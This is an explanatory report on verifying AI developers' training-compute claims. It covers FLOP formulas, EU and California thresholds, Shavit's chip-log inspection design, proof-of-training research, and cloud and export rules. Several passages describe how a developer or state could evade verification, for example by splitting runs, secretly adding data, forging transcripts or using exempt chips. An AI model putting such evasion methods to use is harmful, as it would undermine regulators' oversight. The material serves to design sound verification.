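# How to verify AI developers' claims about training compute

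## What a training compute claim says and who checks it now

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that chips perform to train an AI model. It is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers with fractional parts, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Lawmakers use training compute as a rough stand-in for how capable, and so how risky, a model may be. Several laws place duties on a developer only when training compute exceeds a set number of FLOP, called a compute threshold. For most models, only the developer knows how much compute was used. Proposals for checking it therefore involve a Prover (the developer or chip owner), who wants to show that a claim about training compute is true, and a Verifier (a regulator, auditor or foreign government), who checks the claim.

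### Two ways to count

The first way starts from the model. A language model learns from tokens (words or pieces of words) by adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, which also go by the name of weights. The usual approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter for each training token. The forward pass takes 2, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many, adding another 4. Many current models use only some of their parameters on each token, and for those models the formula includes only the active parameters.

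The second way starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × share of peak achieved

For a model with 200 billion active parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, the first formula gives 6 × (2×10^11) × (2×10^13) = 2.4×10^25 FLOP. Suppose the developer uses 20,000 H100s, Nvidia data-centre chips that each have a peak of roughly 10^15 FLOP/s. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, but if these reach 40% of their peak, together they perform 8×10^18 FLOP/s and finish training in 3 million seconds, or about 35 days.

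If the developer declares this model and the cluster turns out to have run for 70 days, the discrepancy needs an explanation. It may be innocent, because 70 days at 20% of peak gives the same total. The share of peak achieved is the weakest input to the hardware count. Engineers commonly calculate it by dividing the model-based count by what the chips could have done, in which case the hardware count merely repeats the model-based one. The hardware count is an independent check only when the share comes from some other measurement.

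### Why honest counts differ

Two developers could do identical work and truthfully report different totals, for example if only one of them counts reinforcement learning. In this later stage of training, a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the scores they receive. Producing an attempt takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and learning from it takes 6 more. If the example model generated 10 trillion tokens of attempts and trained on all of them, this stage would add 1.6×10^25 FLOP and bring the total to 4×10^25. A developer who counts only pretraining, the first stage, would report 2.4×10^25.

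Repeated operations cause a similar gap. To save memory, developers often have chips discard the intermediate results of the forward pass and recompute them for the backward pass. With full recomputation, the 6 in the formula becomes an 8, so the chips in the example run perform 3.2×10^25 FLOP, while the original formula gives 2.4×10^25. Near a threshold, the choice between these two counts decides the legal outcome. A run of 8×10^24 FLOP by the formula is 1.07×10^25 when counted by the operations the chips perform, which is over the European threshold. Work redone after a crash raises the same difficulty.

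The legal texts partly settle what counts as training compute. California's statute expressly includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The European Union's AI Act refers to the cumulative compute used for training, and one of its recitals extends this to activities meant to improve the model before release, such as synthetic data generation (having a model write training text). California's definition does not mention synthetic data, so the same model could have a different correct total under each law.

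### The thresholds and the regulators' powers

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider declares the training compute itself, and must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission can demand the technical documentation, which must cover the computing resources and training time, and any further information it needs to assess compliance. It can also evaluate the model, with access to source code if necessary, and fine the provider for incorrect or misleading answers. However, the Act does not set out a procedure for comparing the declared total with the computation the chips performed.

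California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets a threshold ten times higher. According to the National Law Review, it covers models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", so developers can't avoid it by switching to integer arithmetic. Anyone who trains such a model is a "frontier developer", and those whose annual revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million have heavier duties. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the definition also includes a person who "intends to use" that much computing power, so a compute claim can be a forecast made before the training run has finished.

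California's law requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, but the report need not state the training compute. In practice, the developer decides whether the law applies. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation (Steptoe, *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*), but to bring a case over an undeclared model would first have to find out that it had exceeded the law's compute threshold. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030. Legislators removed that requirement, along with the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, according to a California Assembly analysis.

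In place of that power, the Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year and makes recommendations to the legislature. The statute, published by Public.Law as *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, tells the department to aim for simple definitions that are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer" and that let a developer know early, ideally before training begins, whether the law will apply. These aims conflict somewhat, because a developer can easily know its planned FLOP total in advance, but that total is very hard for anyone else to confirm. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* listing.

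New York and Illinois have followed California with their own frontier AI laws (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10^26 threshold as California's law, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she announced an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement California's SB 53, describes the model behind these laws, in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and government bodies check the claims. So far, companies' FLOP counts have received little verification.

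### What outsiders can work out

A third party without access to a developer's records can still make an outside estimate, a figure for training compute worked out from public information. The research group Epoch AI estimates how much computing capacity each leading developer uses. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* lists its sources as developers' disclosures of electrical power, financial filings, outside analysts' estimates and Epoch AI's own study of large data centres. Epoch AI has to separate the hardware a developer uses from the hardware it owns, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. The estimate covers everything a developer does with its chips, including research and serving customers, so it sets an upper limit on training compute. However, outsiders cannot see how the developer divided that capacity among runs or how long each run lasted.

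On the model side, the missing inputs are the number of active parameters and the token count. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), shows how much compute estimates depend on them. Vladimir Nesov, who regularly publishes outside estimates, had estimated the initial training of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models at 3×10^26 FLOP. After Anthropic disclosed lower figures in December 2026, Nesov revised the inputs. The totals below are calculated with the formula given earlier.

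| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Training compute | 3.0×10^26 FLOP | 7.3×10^25 FLOP |

Neither set of inputs is absurd, but the resulting estimates fall on opposite sides of California's threshold. Errors grow quickly because estimators commonly assume that a larger model is trained on more tokens, so a mistake about model size also distorts the token count, and the compute estimate multiplies the two.

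Nesov's guess about size rests partly on Anthropic's profit margin from running the model for customers. A larger model costs more to run, but the margin indicates size only if one knows how efficiently the chips work. Nesov had assumed 60 to 70% of peak and now suspects nearer 40%. Compute estimates also depend on the number format, because chips of the H100's generation perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Nesov puts the ratio for Nvidia's newer Rubin chips at 4.4. An estimator who knows the exact number of chips and days but guesses the format wrong can miss the total by a factor of two to four.

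### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

The figures that prompted this revision came out on 4 December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, made the same point on social media and, according to the opening post of the LessWrong discussion, confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Four days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had attacked a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 FLOP as roughly a hundred times below the training compute of the leading models. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could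 Raise Costs* (2026) put those models at about 10^27 FLOP.

The two figures could both be correct, because "most" allows for exceptions. Nesov reads Anthropic's statement as consistent with its largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 FLOP. If Anthropic is right, SB 53's requirement to publish a report on each new frontier model does not apply to most of the Claude models of 2026.

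This too is a developer's unaudited claim. Anthropic gave a general bound with no list of models, and nobody outside the company has checked it. Its incentives are mixed. As IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports, McCandlish acknowledged that laboratories keep these numbers private for competitive reasons and that publishing them has a cost. Anthropic has also argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP, which McCandlish expects would affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals. That makes it less likely that the company is understating its compute to escape regulation. On the other hand, a low figure supports the policy Anthropic was already advocating and makes its engineers look efficient. (Whether such figures mean that compute is the wrong thing to regulate is a separate argument.)

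Outside estimates cannot settle the matter, since Nesov changed his inputs to fit Anthropic's statement and his new total is no longer independent evidence for it. In March 2025, the business scholar Ethan Mollick had already published an article when Anthropic contacted him to say that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model, in a note that Willison (2025) reproduced. In both cases the public learned of the error because the developer chose to correct it. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the allocation of computing among the things they would monitor. That could in time let outsiders check the numbers, though how a company allocates its computing is a different measure from the FLOP total of one model.

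### Positive and negative claims

The Prover can support a positive claim, such as "This model took 2.4×10^25 FLOP to train", with the records of the one run it concerns. No single run's records can establish a negative claim, such as "We trained nothing above 10^26 FLOP". The laws also depend on negative claims, because a developer who files nothing is in effect making one.

The example cluster's 20,000 chips finish the declared run in 35 days. In the other 330 days of the year, at the same 40% of peak, they could perform another 2.3×10^26 FLOP, enough for two undeclared runs above California's threshold. Even a flawless proof of the declared run would not rule out those additional runs.

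*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) addresses the negative claim directly, with rival governments in mind. It proposes to locate the chips, rule out facilities that could not support a large run, and show that the remaining ones did not carry one out. The last step relies on compute accounting, in which the Prover keeps a register of what its chips did, the Verifier tests whether the register is accurate, and the two work out whether enough chip time remains unexplained to hide a violation.

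A Verifier who leaves out smaller sites may miss a training run altogether, because developers can spread a run over several sites. Scher and Thiergart give 5,000 chips as an example of a site that could contribute to a larger run. Alone, 5,000 H100s at 40% of peak performance would need about 19 months to reach 10^26 FLOP. Ten such sites together would need 58 days, not counting time lost to slow connections between them.

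A verifier needs to know what is counted, which chips exist, and what those chips did. Statutes and guidance can define what is counted. Reporting duties on data centres and cloud providers mainly concern which chips exist, while Yonadav Shavit's 2023 design for inspecting chips is an attempt to establish what they did.

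## Shavit's 2023 design for checking training runs from chip logs

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way for a Verifier to find out what a developer's chips have been doing without seeing the developer's data or weights. The aim is to catch any large training run that breaks an agreed rule, with a probability that the Verifier chooses in advance. The rule might limit training compute, or it might concern the training data or the finished model's score on some test. Shavit, then at Harvard University, intended the design for governments overseeing companies on their own territory and for governments checking one another under a treaty.

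The design assumes the Prover is what cryptographers call a covert adversary, one that would gain from breaking the rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. It may have the skills of a state hacking agency and be willing to tamper with its own chips. But it won't turn inspectors away, because refusing would suggest guilt, as in a financial audit. The design therefore can't restrain a government willing to break the agreement openly.

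### From the chip to the verdict

A large model's weights do not fit in one chip's memory, so each chip holds only a part, called a shard, which changes with every training step. In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it, interrupts work at random moments and copies the shard to storage that the Prover keeps. The firmware also computes a hash of the copy, a short fingerprint that identifies the shard without revealing it. It then either saves the hash in on-chip memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server the Verifier trusts. This record is called a weight snapshot. The timing must be random because a Prover who knew the schedule could load fake weights just beforehand. Snapshots must also be rare, because other chips may stand idle while one makes its copy. Shavit's examples assume one snapshot per chip every ten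 days on average.

The Verifier cannot interpret a hash until the Prover explains where it came from, so the Prover keeps a training transcript for every run. The transcript contains the settings (including the random seed), the training data in order, and full copies of the weights saved at intervals, called checkpoints. The millions or billions of values in a shard follow almost deterministically from this history. The Prover regularly reports the snapshot hashes together with hashes of the transcripts that account for them, which commits it to an account of the training before it knows which parts the Verifier will check.

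The Verifier then picks chips at random and inspects them in the data centre or at a neutral site. An inspector confirms each chip's serial number, reads the stored hashes and looks for signs of tampering. Shavit doesn't rely on remote reports alone because someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its security features. Most such attacks leave damage that an inspector could find.

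Each snapshot on a sampled chip needs a matching transcript, even if it came from a tiny experiment, because an unexplained shard could just as easily belong to a huge run. The Prover can therefore support a claim that no forbidden run took place by accounting for whatever the sampled chips recorded, without having to prove the claim directly.

The Prover and Verifier check a transcript on a trusted cluster, a set of chips that both sides trust, with no outside connection or permanent storage. The Prover loads the real transcript, and the cluster checks that it matches the hashes reported earlier. The cluster then reruns selected segments of training. For each segment, it starts from a checkpoint, trains on the declared data for a set number of steps, and measures how far the resulting weights are from the ones the Prover recorded. The Verifier learns only whether the transcript passed. If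 the transcript is genuine, the cluster can then test it against the rule. For a compute limit, this test requires little more than the number of parameters and training tokens.

Random inspection works only if the Verifier's list of chips is complete, so Shavit also proposes a chip-owner directory. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants could make chips at the 14-nanometre scale or below, as efficient AI chips require. An international consortium would count these plants' output, follow the chips through cutting and packaging, and record the final owner of each one. If a chip went missing on the way, its last holder would be responsible. Owners would report resales and losses. The inspections would also test the directory, since a Prover who had secretly sold a chip could not show it to inspectors.

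### How many chips to inspect

The number of inspections comes from this formula:

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H / (aTC)) × (1 − e^(−f·Tm)))] × Tm / T

- s is the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period
- p is the desired probability of catching the run
- H is the size of run to be caught, in FLOP
- a is the number of FLOP one chip can perform in a day
- T is the length of the run in days
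- C is the number of chips the Prover owns
- f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day
- Tm is the length of a monitoring period in days

A run of H FLOP that lasts T days needs at least H/(aT) chips. Dividing by C gives the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part. A chip that took part has saved at least one snapshot during the monitoring period with probability 1 − e^(−f·Tm). The product of these two probabilities, q, is the chance that a single inspection finds evidence. All s inspections fail to find evidence with probability (1 − q)^s, and setting this equal to 1 − p gives s. The last factor in the formula, Tm/T, spreads the inspections over the several monitoring periods of a long run.

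Suppose a Prover has one million H100s, each capable of 8.64×10^19 FLOP a day, and let p = 0.9, f = 0.1 and T = Tm = 30 days. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs at least 38,580 chips, or 3.9% of the total. About 95% of those will have saved a snapshot, so q is 3.7%, and the Verifier has to inspect about 62 chips a month. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs only a tenth as many chips, so the Verifier has to inspect about 627 a month.

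These figures come with a condition. A snapshot from the first H FLOP of a run proves nothing, because the Prover could have stopped before reaching the limit. If the run goes only slightly over, there is almost no time in which a chip could save an incriminating snapshot. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least 2H, which spend a further H FLOP beyond the limit. A Verifier who wants the guarantee to start at the legal limit has to set H to half of it, which roughly doubles the work:

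| H in the formula | Smallest run covered | Fewest chips that could perform H in 30 days | Inspections a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 2×10^26 | 38,580 | about 62 |
| 5×10^25 | 10^26 | 19,290 | about 125 |
| 10^25 | 2×10^25 | 3,858 | about 627 |
| 5×10^24 | 10^25 | 1,929 | about 1,255 |

The result also depends on a, the speed at which the chips work. Shavit cautiously assumes that they run at their full 16-bit speed. At a more realistic 40% of peak, the 10^26 run would need two and a half times as many chips, and 24 inspections a month would be enough. A Prover who trained with 8-bit numbers could need only about half as many chips as at full 16-bit speed, so more inspections would be needed.

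Shavit's own table covers smaller stocks. It lists 771 inspections a year to catch a run of 9.9×10^24 FLOP among 100,000 H100s. The exact formula gives about 758, and the difference disappears if one replaces ln(1 − x) with −x, a common approximation for small x. Shavit also imagined a worldwide stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP among them would take roughly 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that is 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The number of inspections grows in proportion to total computing capacity, so a stock ten times larger would need some 2,300 inspectors to catch a run of the same size.

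A Prover can barely lower its chance of being caught by using fewer chips for longer. With a tenth of the chips, each inspection is a tenth as likely to hit one of them, but the run lasts ten times as long, so the Verifier makes ten times as many inspections. If the Verifier has set the inspections for a 90% chance of catching the 10^26 run if it takes 30 days, stretching the run to a hundred times that length lowers the chance to about 89.5%, and the Prover has to wait eight years for its model. Across the cases Shavit tried, the reduction was always below 5%.

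Using more chips for less time is worse for the Prover. The total chip-time stays the same, so the expected number of snapshots does too, but they are spread over more chips. In the example, about 36,700 chips hold evidence after a 30-day run. If the Prover instead finishes the run in three days on ten times as many chips, only 26% of them save a snapshot, but that is about 100,000 chips.

Several Provers could also each contribute a small share of their chips to a joint training run, so that an audit of any one Prover would probably miss the run. Shavit proposes treating them all as one Prover and sampling from their combined chips. This takes far more inspections and is practical only for the largest runs.

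### Proving that a transcript is genuine

The sampling arithmetic assumes that one snapshot is enough to expose a forbidden run. That is true only if the Prover cannot invent a harmless transcript that matches the snapshot, and Shavit had no way to rule this out.

The nearest existing method was Proof-of-Learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021 to settle disputes over who had trained a model. The trainer saves checkpoints during training, and a checker reruns a few of the segments between them. The method is meant to stop someone who has stolen the final weights from forging a training record with less computation than the training took.

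Shavit needs something stronger, which he calls Proof-of-Training-Transcript. It consists of one procedure for the Prover to follow while training and reporting, and another for the Verifier to follow when checking. The Verifier must accept the true transcript with high probability, and it must be impractically expensive to produce a substantially different transcript that also passes. Here the forger is the party that did the training, so it can start from the true transcript. It may also be willing to spend more on the forgery than the original run cost, for example if it is a government that badly wants a forbidden model.

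Researchers had already found ways to fool Proof-of-Learning, and nobody had proved any version of it secure. Part of the difficulty is that two honest runs with the same data and settings can produce different weights because of small hardware differences. The Verifier therefore has to accept some mismatch, which a forger can try to exploit. Rerunning everything would take as much compute as the training itself.

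Shavit offered partial defences, one of which bears directly on compute limits. A Prover could report one long run as several short ones, each starting from the weights where the last one ended, so that none exceeds the limit. This fails if every run has to begin from random weights generated by a public method from a short seed, because the Verifier can then check the starting point. Another defence is for the Prover to commit to its settings and data before training, when it cannot yet know what a later snapshot will contain. Such a commitment doesn't carry over easily to reinforcement learning, because much of the data does not exist beforehand.

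Later in 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, addressed a narrower problem, Proof-of-Training-Data, which involves verifying only that the Prover has declared the right data. Because a model briefly remembers what it has just seen, its error on a piece of training text is unusually low at the next checkpoint and then rises again. A Verifier can look for this dip in error on the data that supposedly produced each checkpoint. They also derived the starting weights and the data order from a hash of the dataset, which makes it hard to design data that steers training towards a chosen result.

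They trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on about 8.8 billion tokens and also examined public checkpoints of Pythia, a family of language models, with up to 1 billion parameters. Testing 1% of the data in each segment took 1.3% as much compute as the original training, not counting any segments the Verifier later reran. By the usual formula, the GPT-2 run used 6.5×10^18 FLOP, about one 15-millionth of California's threshold.

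Two of the attacks Choi and colleagues simulated would help a Prover understate its compute. In the first, the Prover joins the start of one run to the end of another and never reports the second run's earlier training. This was detectable because the weights jumped at the join and the later checkpoints hadn't memorized the data reported before it. In the second, the Prover secretly trains on extra data. The memorization test missed this, since the Verifier can't test for data it doesn't know about. But adding 50% more data to a segment made the weights move suspiciously far, and a rerun confirmed the mismatch. Choi and colleagues concede that a modest addition to a few segments would escape detection. That is a serious gap for anyone looking for a backdoor or a copyrighted book. It matters less for checking compute, because a Prover who wants to hide half of a run has to add data to almost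 every segment, and rerunning a few random segments would probably reveal it.

Their method does not cover reinforcement learning. It also lets the Verifier see the data and weights, so keeping those secret would still require something like Shavit's trusted cluster.

### Proofs of training in 2026

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) improves the reruns by comparing gradients (the corrections that training makes to the weights) instead of the distance between checkpoints. The team tested several checking methods by slightly altering the training of a 4-billion-parameter language model so that it would give chosen wrong answers. Against a memory test modelled on Choi and colleagues' work, 86% of these attacks succeeded, the same as with no check. A Proof-of-Learning check stopped every attack when it compared the weights after each step, but none when the checkpoints were 2,000 steps apart.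 The gradient check stopped them all at both spacings. Spacing matters because nobody can store a full copy of a very large model after every step. But the team tested only fine-tuning and similar small jobs, and their check reveals the training data to the checkers. Attacks of this kind also change what a model learns while barely affecting the FLOP count.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that reliably caught secretly added data that the memory test had missed. The software records a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update and reruns a random 1% of updates. It slowed the training of a 2-billion-parameter model by at most 19%. To reach that speed, Liu and Sharma run a deliberately scrambled program on the trainer's own machine and assume that the trainer cannot forge its behaviour. That assumption may be reasonable for academic leaderboards, their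 main interest, but it is much harder to justify against Shavit's opponent, which has a state's hackers behind it.

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, tested whether a Verifier could skip the reruns and check only statistics from the training run, using models with at most 500,000 parameters. None of the statistical detectors they tested scored fabricated runs that replayed genuine statistics as more anomalous than honest ones, and only reruns caught the fabrications. The odds of detection are calculated the same way as for chips. If a tenth of the segments are fake, rerunning 22 random ones has a 90% chance of finding at least one fake, provided the Prover couldn't predict which ones would be chosen.

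Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for a trusted cluster. These are cryptographic proofs that a computation was done correctly, and they reveal nothing else about it. Shavit dismissed them as too slow for billion-parameter training, and they are still slow. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that proving a single step of a light form of fine-tuning, on models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

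In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argued in June 2026 that this cost is avoidable. In their design, the developer commits to hashes of its intermediate results during training, devices on the network cables record the traffic between machines, and the developer later proves only the few steps that an auditor picks. Nobody has built this system, but they estimate that it would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model and that a working prototype is about three years away. The paper lists thirteen open problems, including how to handle reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. Many leading models rely on both.

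Researchers can now catch several kinds of forgery that worked in 2023, with tolerable overhead, on models of up to a few billion parameters. None of these projects tested the whole process from a chip's snapshot to a verified transcript, or a run close to the legal thresholds. Scher and Thiergart estimate that on-chip logging is one to five years away, while *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists it only as requiring research and development.

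### Chips and models the design does not cover

Even with a perfect proof of training, some computing would go unmonitored. By 2023 manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features that logging needs, and governments may be unable to modify or even find them. Shavit accepts that, because of these chips and less efficient consumer hardware, the system cannot reliably detect training runs below a certain size. This hardware should matter less as newer chips outpace it, but only if the newer chips have the logging firmware.

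Many owners also use AI chips for other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no reliable way for firmware to distinguish this work from training. Until one exists, some chips have to be exempt, and the guarantee covers only the chips that the Prover agrees to have monitored. Even a small exemption could allow a large training run. An owner who exempted 5% of a million H100s would have 50,000 unmonitored chips, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two months.

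The design deliberately excludes small training runs. Shavit recognises that a small model, or a modified copy of a large one, can do serious harm, but considers policing people's own computers unacceptable. The system also cannot control a forbidden model once it exists, because anyone who obtains the weights can copy them undetected and run them on ordinary hardware.

Finally, the approach assumes that the most dangerous models will still need very large training runs on specialised chips. If better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with a tenth of the compute, the Verifier has to lower H by the same factor and needs about ten times as many inspections to catch the same kind of model.

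## Data centre reports, customer checks by cloud providers and audited company records

Shavit's design can't be used until chips with the right firmware are available. In the meantime, a Verifier can use records that businesses already keep. Data centre owners know how many chips they run, cloud providers bill customers by the hour, and developers track which of their teams used which machines. Most of these records show how much computing power someone had available. This sets an upper limit on the size of a training run, which is sometimes enough for verification.

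### Reports from data centres

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, told the US Commerce Department to collect reports from developers and from the owners of large clusters. Developers had to report any training run, under way or planned, of more than 10^26 operations (10^23 if the model learned mainly from biological sequence data). Cluster owners had to report the location and computing power of each large cluster. A cluster counted as large if its machines were in one data centre, shared a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

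Reaching the reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second takes about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit speed. The 20,000-chip cluster in the earlier example falls far below that, yet at 40% of peak it could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 145 days. The government could have relied only on what the developer said about such a run. The cluster reports were more useful for the biggest sites. A cluster at the threshold could complete the same run in 29 days, also at 40% of peak, so if its owner reported it and no developer reported a run, officials would have had a reason to ask what the cluster was doing.

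In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, proposed a permanent rule. Companies would have had to tell BIS every quarter about any run or cluster above the same computing thresholds, including those planned for the next six months, and then answer its questions. The draft raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second. BIS expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had finalised the rule.

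Even if the rule had taken effect, it would have relied on companies' own answers. It would have shown that a cluster existed and how fast it was, but not what it had computed.

The EU collects reports from data centres, though for energy policy. Since 2024, operators of sites with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment have had to file yearly figures on energy use and equipment with an EU database. About 400 H100s with their servers draw that much power, so the rule covers much smaller sites than the American one did. The example run would take roughly 21 gigawatt-hours, so a site's energy use could in principle show the most training it could have done. But a yearly total for a building that also hosts other customers' work gives only a very loose limit, and only aggregate figures are public. Neither the AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires cluster owners to report their computing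 capacity.

### What a cloud provider can see

Many developers rent their chips, and the companies that rent them out already know who is paying and how much computing they are paying for. In October 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a know-your-customer rule for these providers, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They took the idea from banks, which have to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. A provider would establish the true identity of any customer using more than a set amount of computing, keep records and report high-risk cases to the government. Egan and Heim considered this more precise than banning chip exports, because a provider can cut off a customer at any time, while an exporter cannot recall a chip it has shipped.

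*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives cloud providers four roles. They protect the models and data on their machines (securers), collect information that a government may need (record keepers), check customers' statements about what they are running (verifiers), and refuse or withdraw service (enforcers). Record keeping needs little beyond ordinary billing data. Verifying is harder, because the provider usually can't inspect a customer's work. It may be able to tell training from other uses by the pattern of network traffic and chip activity, but that distinction alone does not give a FLOP total.

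Suppose a provider's bill shows 20,000 H100s rented for 35 days. Running at their full 16-bit speed the whole time, the chips could have performed:

20,000 × 3.02×10^6 × 10^15 ≈ 6×10^25 FLOP

At 16-bit speed, these chips cannot have used more than this amount of compute to train any model. The Verifier can therefore tell from the bill that the rental stayed under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, without anyone seeing the model. The bill is not enough for a limit of 10^25 FLOP, because the chips would have stayed under that only if they averaged less than 17% of their peak speed. The Verifier would then need to know what the chips actually did.

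A bill doesn't show which number format the developer used in training. If it was 8-bit, the ceiling doubles to 1.2×10^26 and no longer rules out a run above 10^26. But to reach 10^26, the developer would have had to keep the chips at 83% of their 8-bit peak for five weeks, about twice the share assumed in the earlier example, so the bill is still fairly strong evidence that the run was smaller.

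The larger gap is that the bill doesn't cover chips the developer owns or rents elsewhere. A second bill of the same size from another provider would raise the 16-bit ceiling to 1.2×10^26. Only someone who receives both providers' reports, and knows that the two customers are the same, could add them up. A second rental from the same provider would raise the ceiling by the same amount if the developer saved the weights and continued the run later. Complete billing records would reveal most of the compute used by heavy renters such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but much less of Google's, because Google trains its models on its own chips and would be reporting on itself.

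### Proposed customer rules and the objections to them

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify every foreign customer's identity and collect their name, address, payment details and IP addresses. Providers and resellers would also have had to tell the department when they knew that a foreign customer's purchase could lead to the training of a large model usable for cyberattacks. The rule did not cover American developers, so it could not have been used to check most of the claims that California's law depends on.

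Commerce had not finalised this rule either when Trump revoked the 2023 order, which was the basis for the training reports. The identity checks kept their legal basis because they rested on an order Trump had signed in January 2021. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have applied to domestic customers. It would have required operators of clusters above 10^20 operations per second to identify any customer buying enough computing to train a model the bill covered, and to assess whether the customer intended to train one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and its successor, SB 53, does not include this requirement.

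Opponents of customer checks worry about privacy. If a record of who rented how many chips, and when, leaks, it can reveal a company's plans to its competitors, even if it includes no data or weights. Some cloud providers also develop models, so the record-keeper may be a competitor. Egan and Heim reply that the checks should apply only above a high threshold, which spares ordinary customers. The privacy objection applies much more strongly to the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, because its identity checks covered foreign customers of every size.

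The cost of customer checks depends on which customers they cover. Cloud providers already count chip-hours for billing, and few customers rent thousands of chips at once. Tracing the real owner behind a chain of companies is harder, but doing it for twenty large customers is much less work than doing it for every foreign account.

The hardest objection to answer is that customers may move to providers in countries without such rules. The usual reply is that American companies design the best AI chips, so the United States can attach conditions to the chips wherever they go. That reply has become more persuasive since November 2026, at least as it applies to Chinese customers.

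### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Since 2009 the Commerce Department had held that renting out computing power was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore use chips in a third country that it could not have imported, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows that position by regulating where the chips go. Anyone exporting or transferring advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China. A data centre that later takes on such customers also needs a licence. Exporters and data centres must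 investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners.

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, although BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for significant computing as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. At 16 bits, the threshold works out at 7.5×10^17 operations per second, or about 760 H100s. The table compares it with the 2023 order, assuming that the chips reach 40% of peak:

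| Cluster | H100s | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the 2023 order's threshold | about 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days |
| The example cluster | 20,000 | 14 days | 145 days |
| At the 2026 rule's threshold | about 760 | 386 days | more than 10 years |

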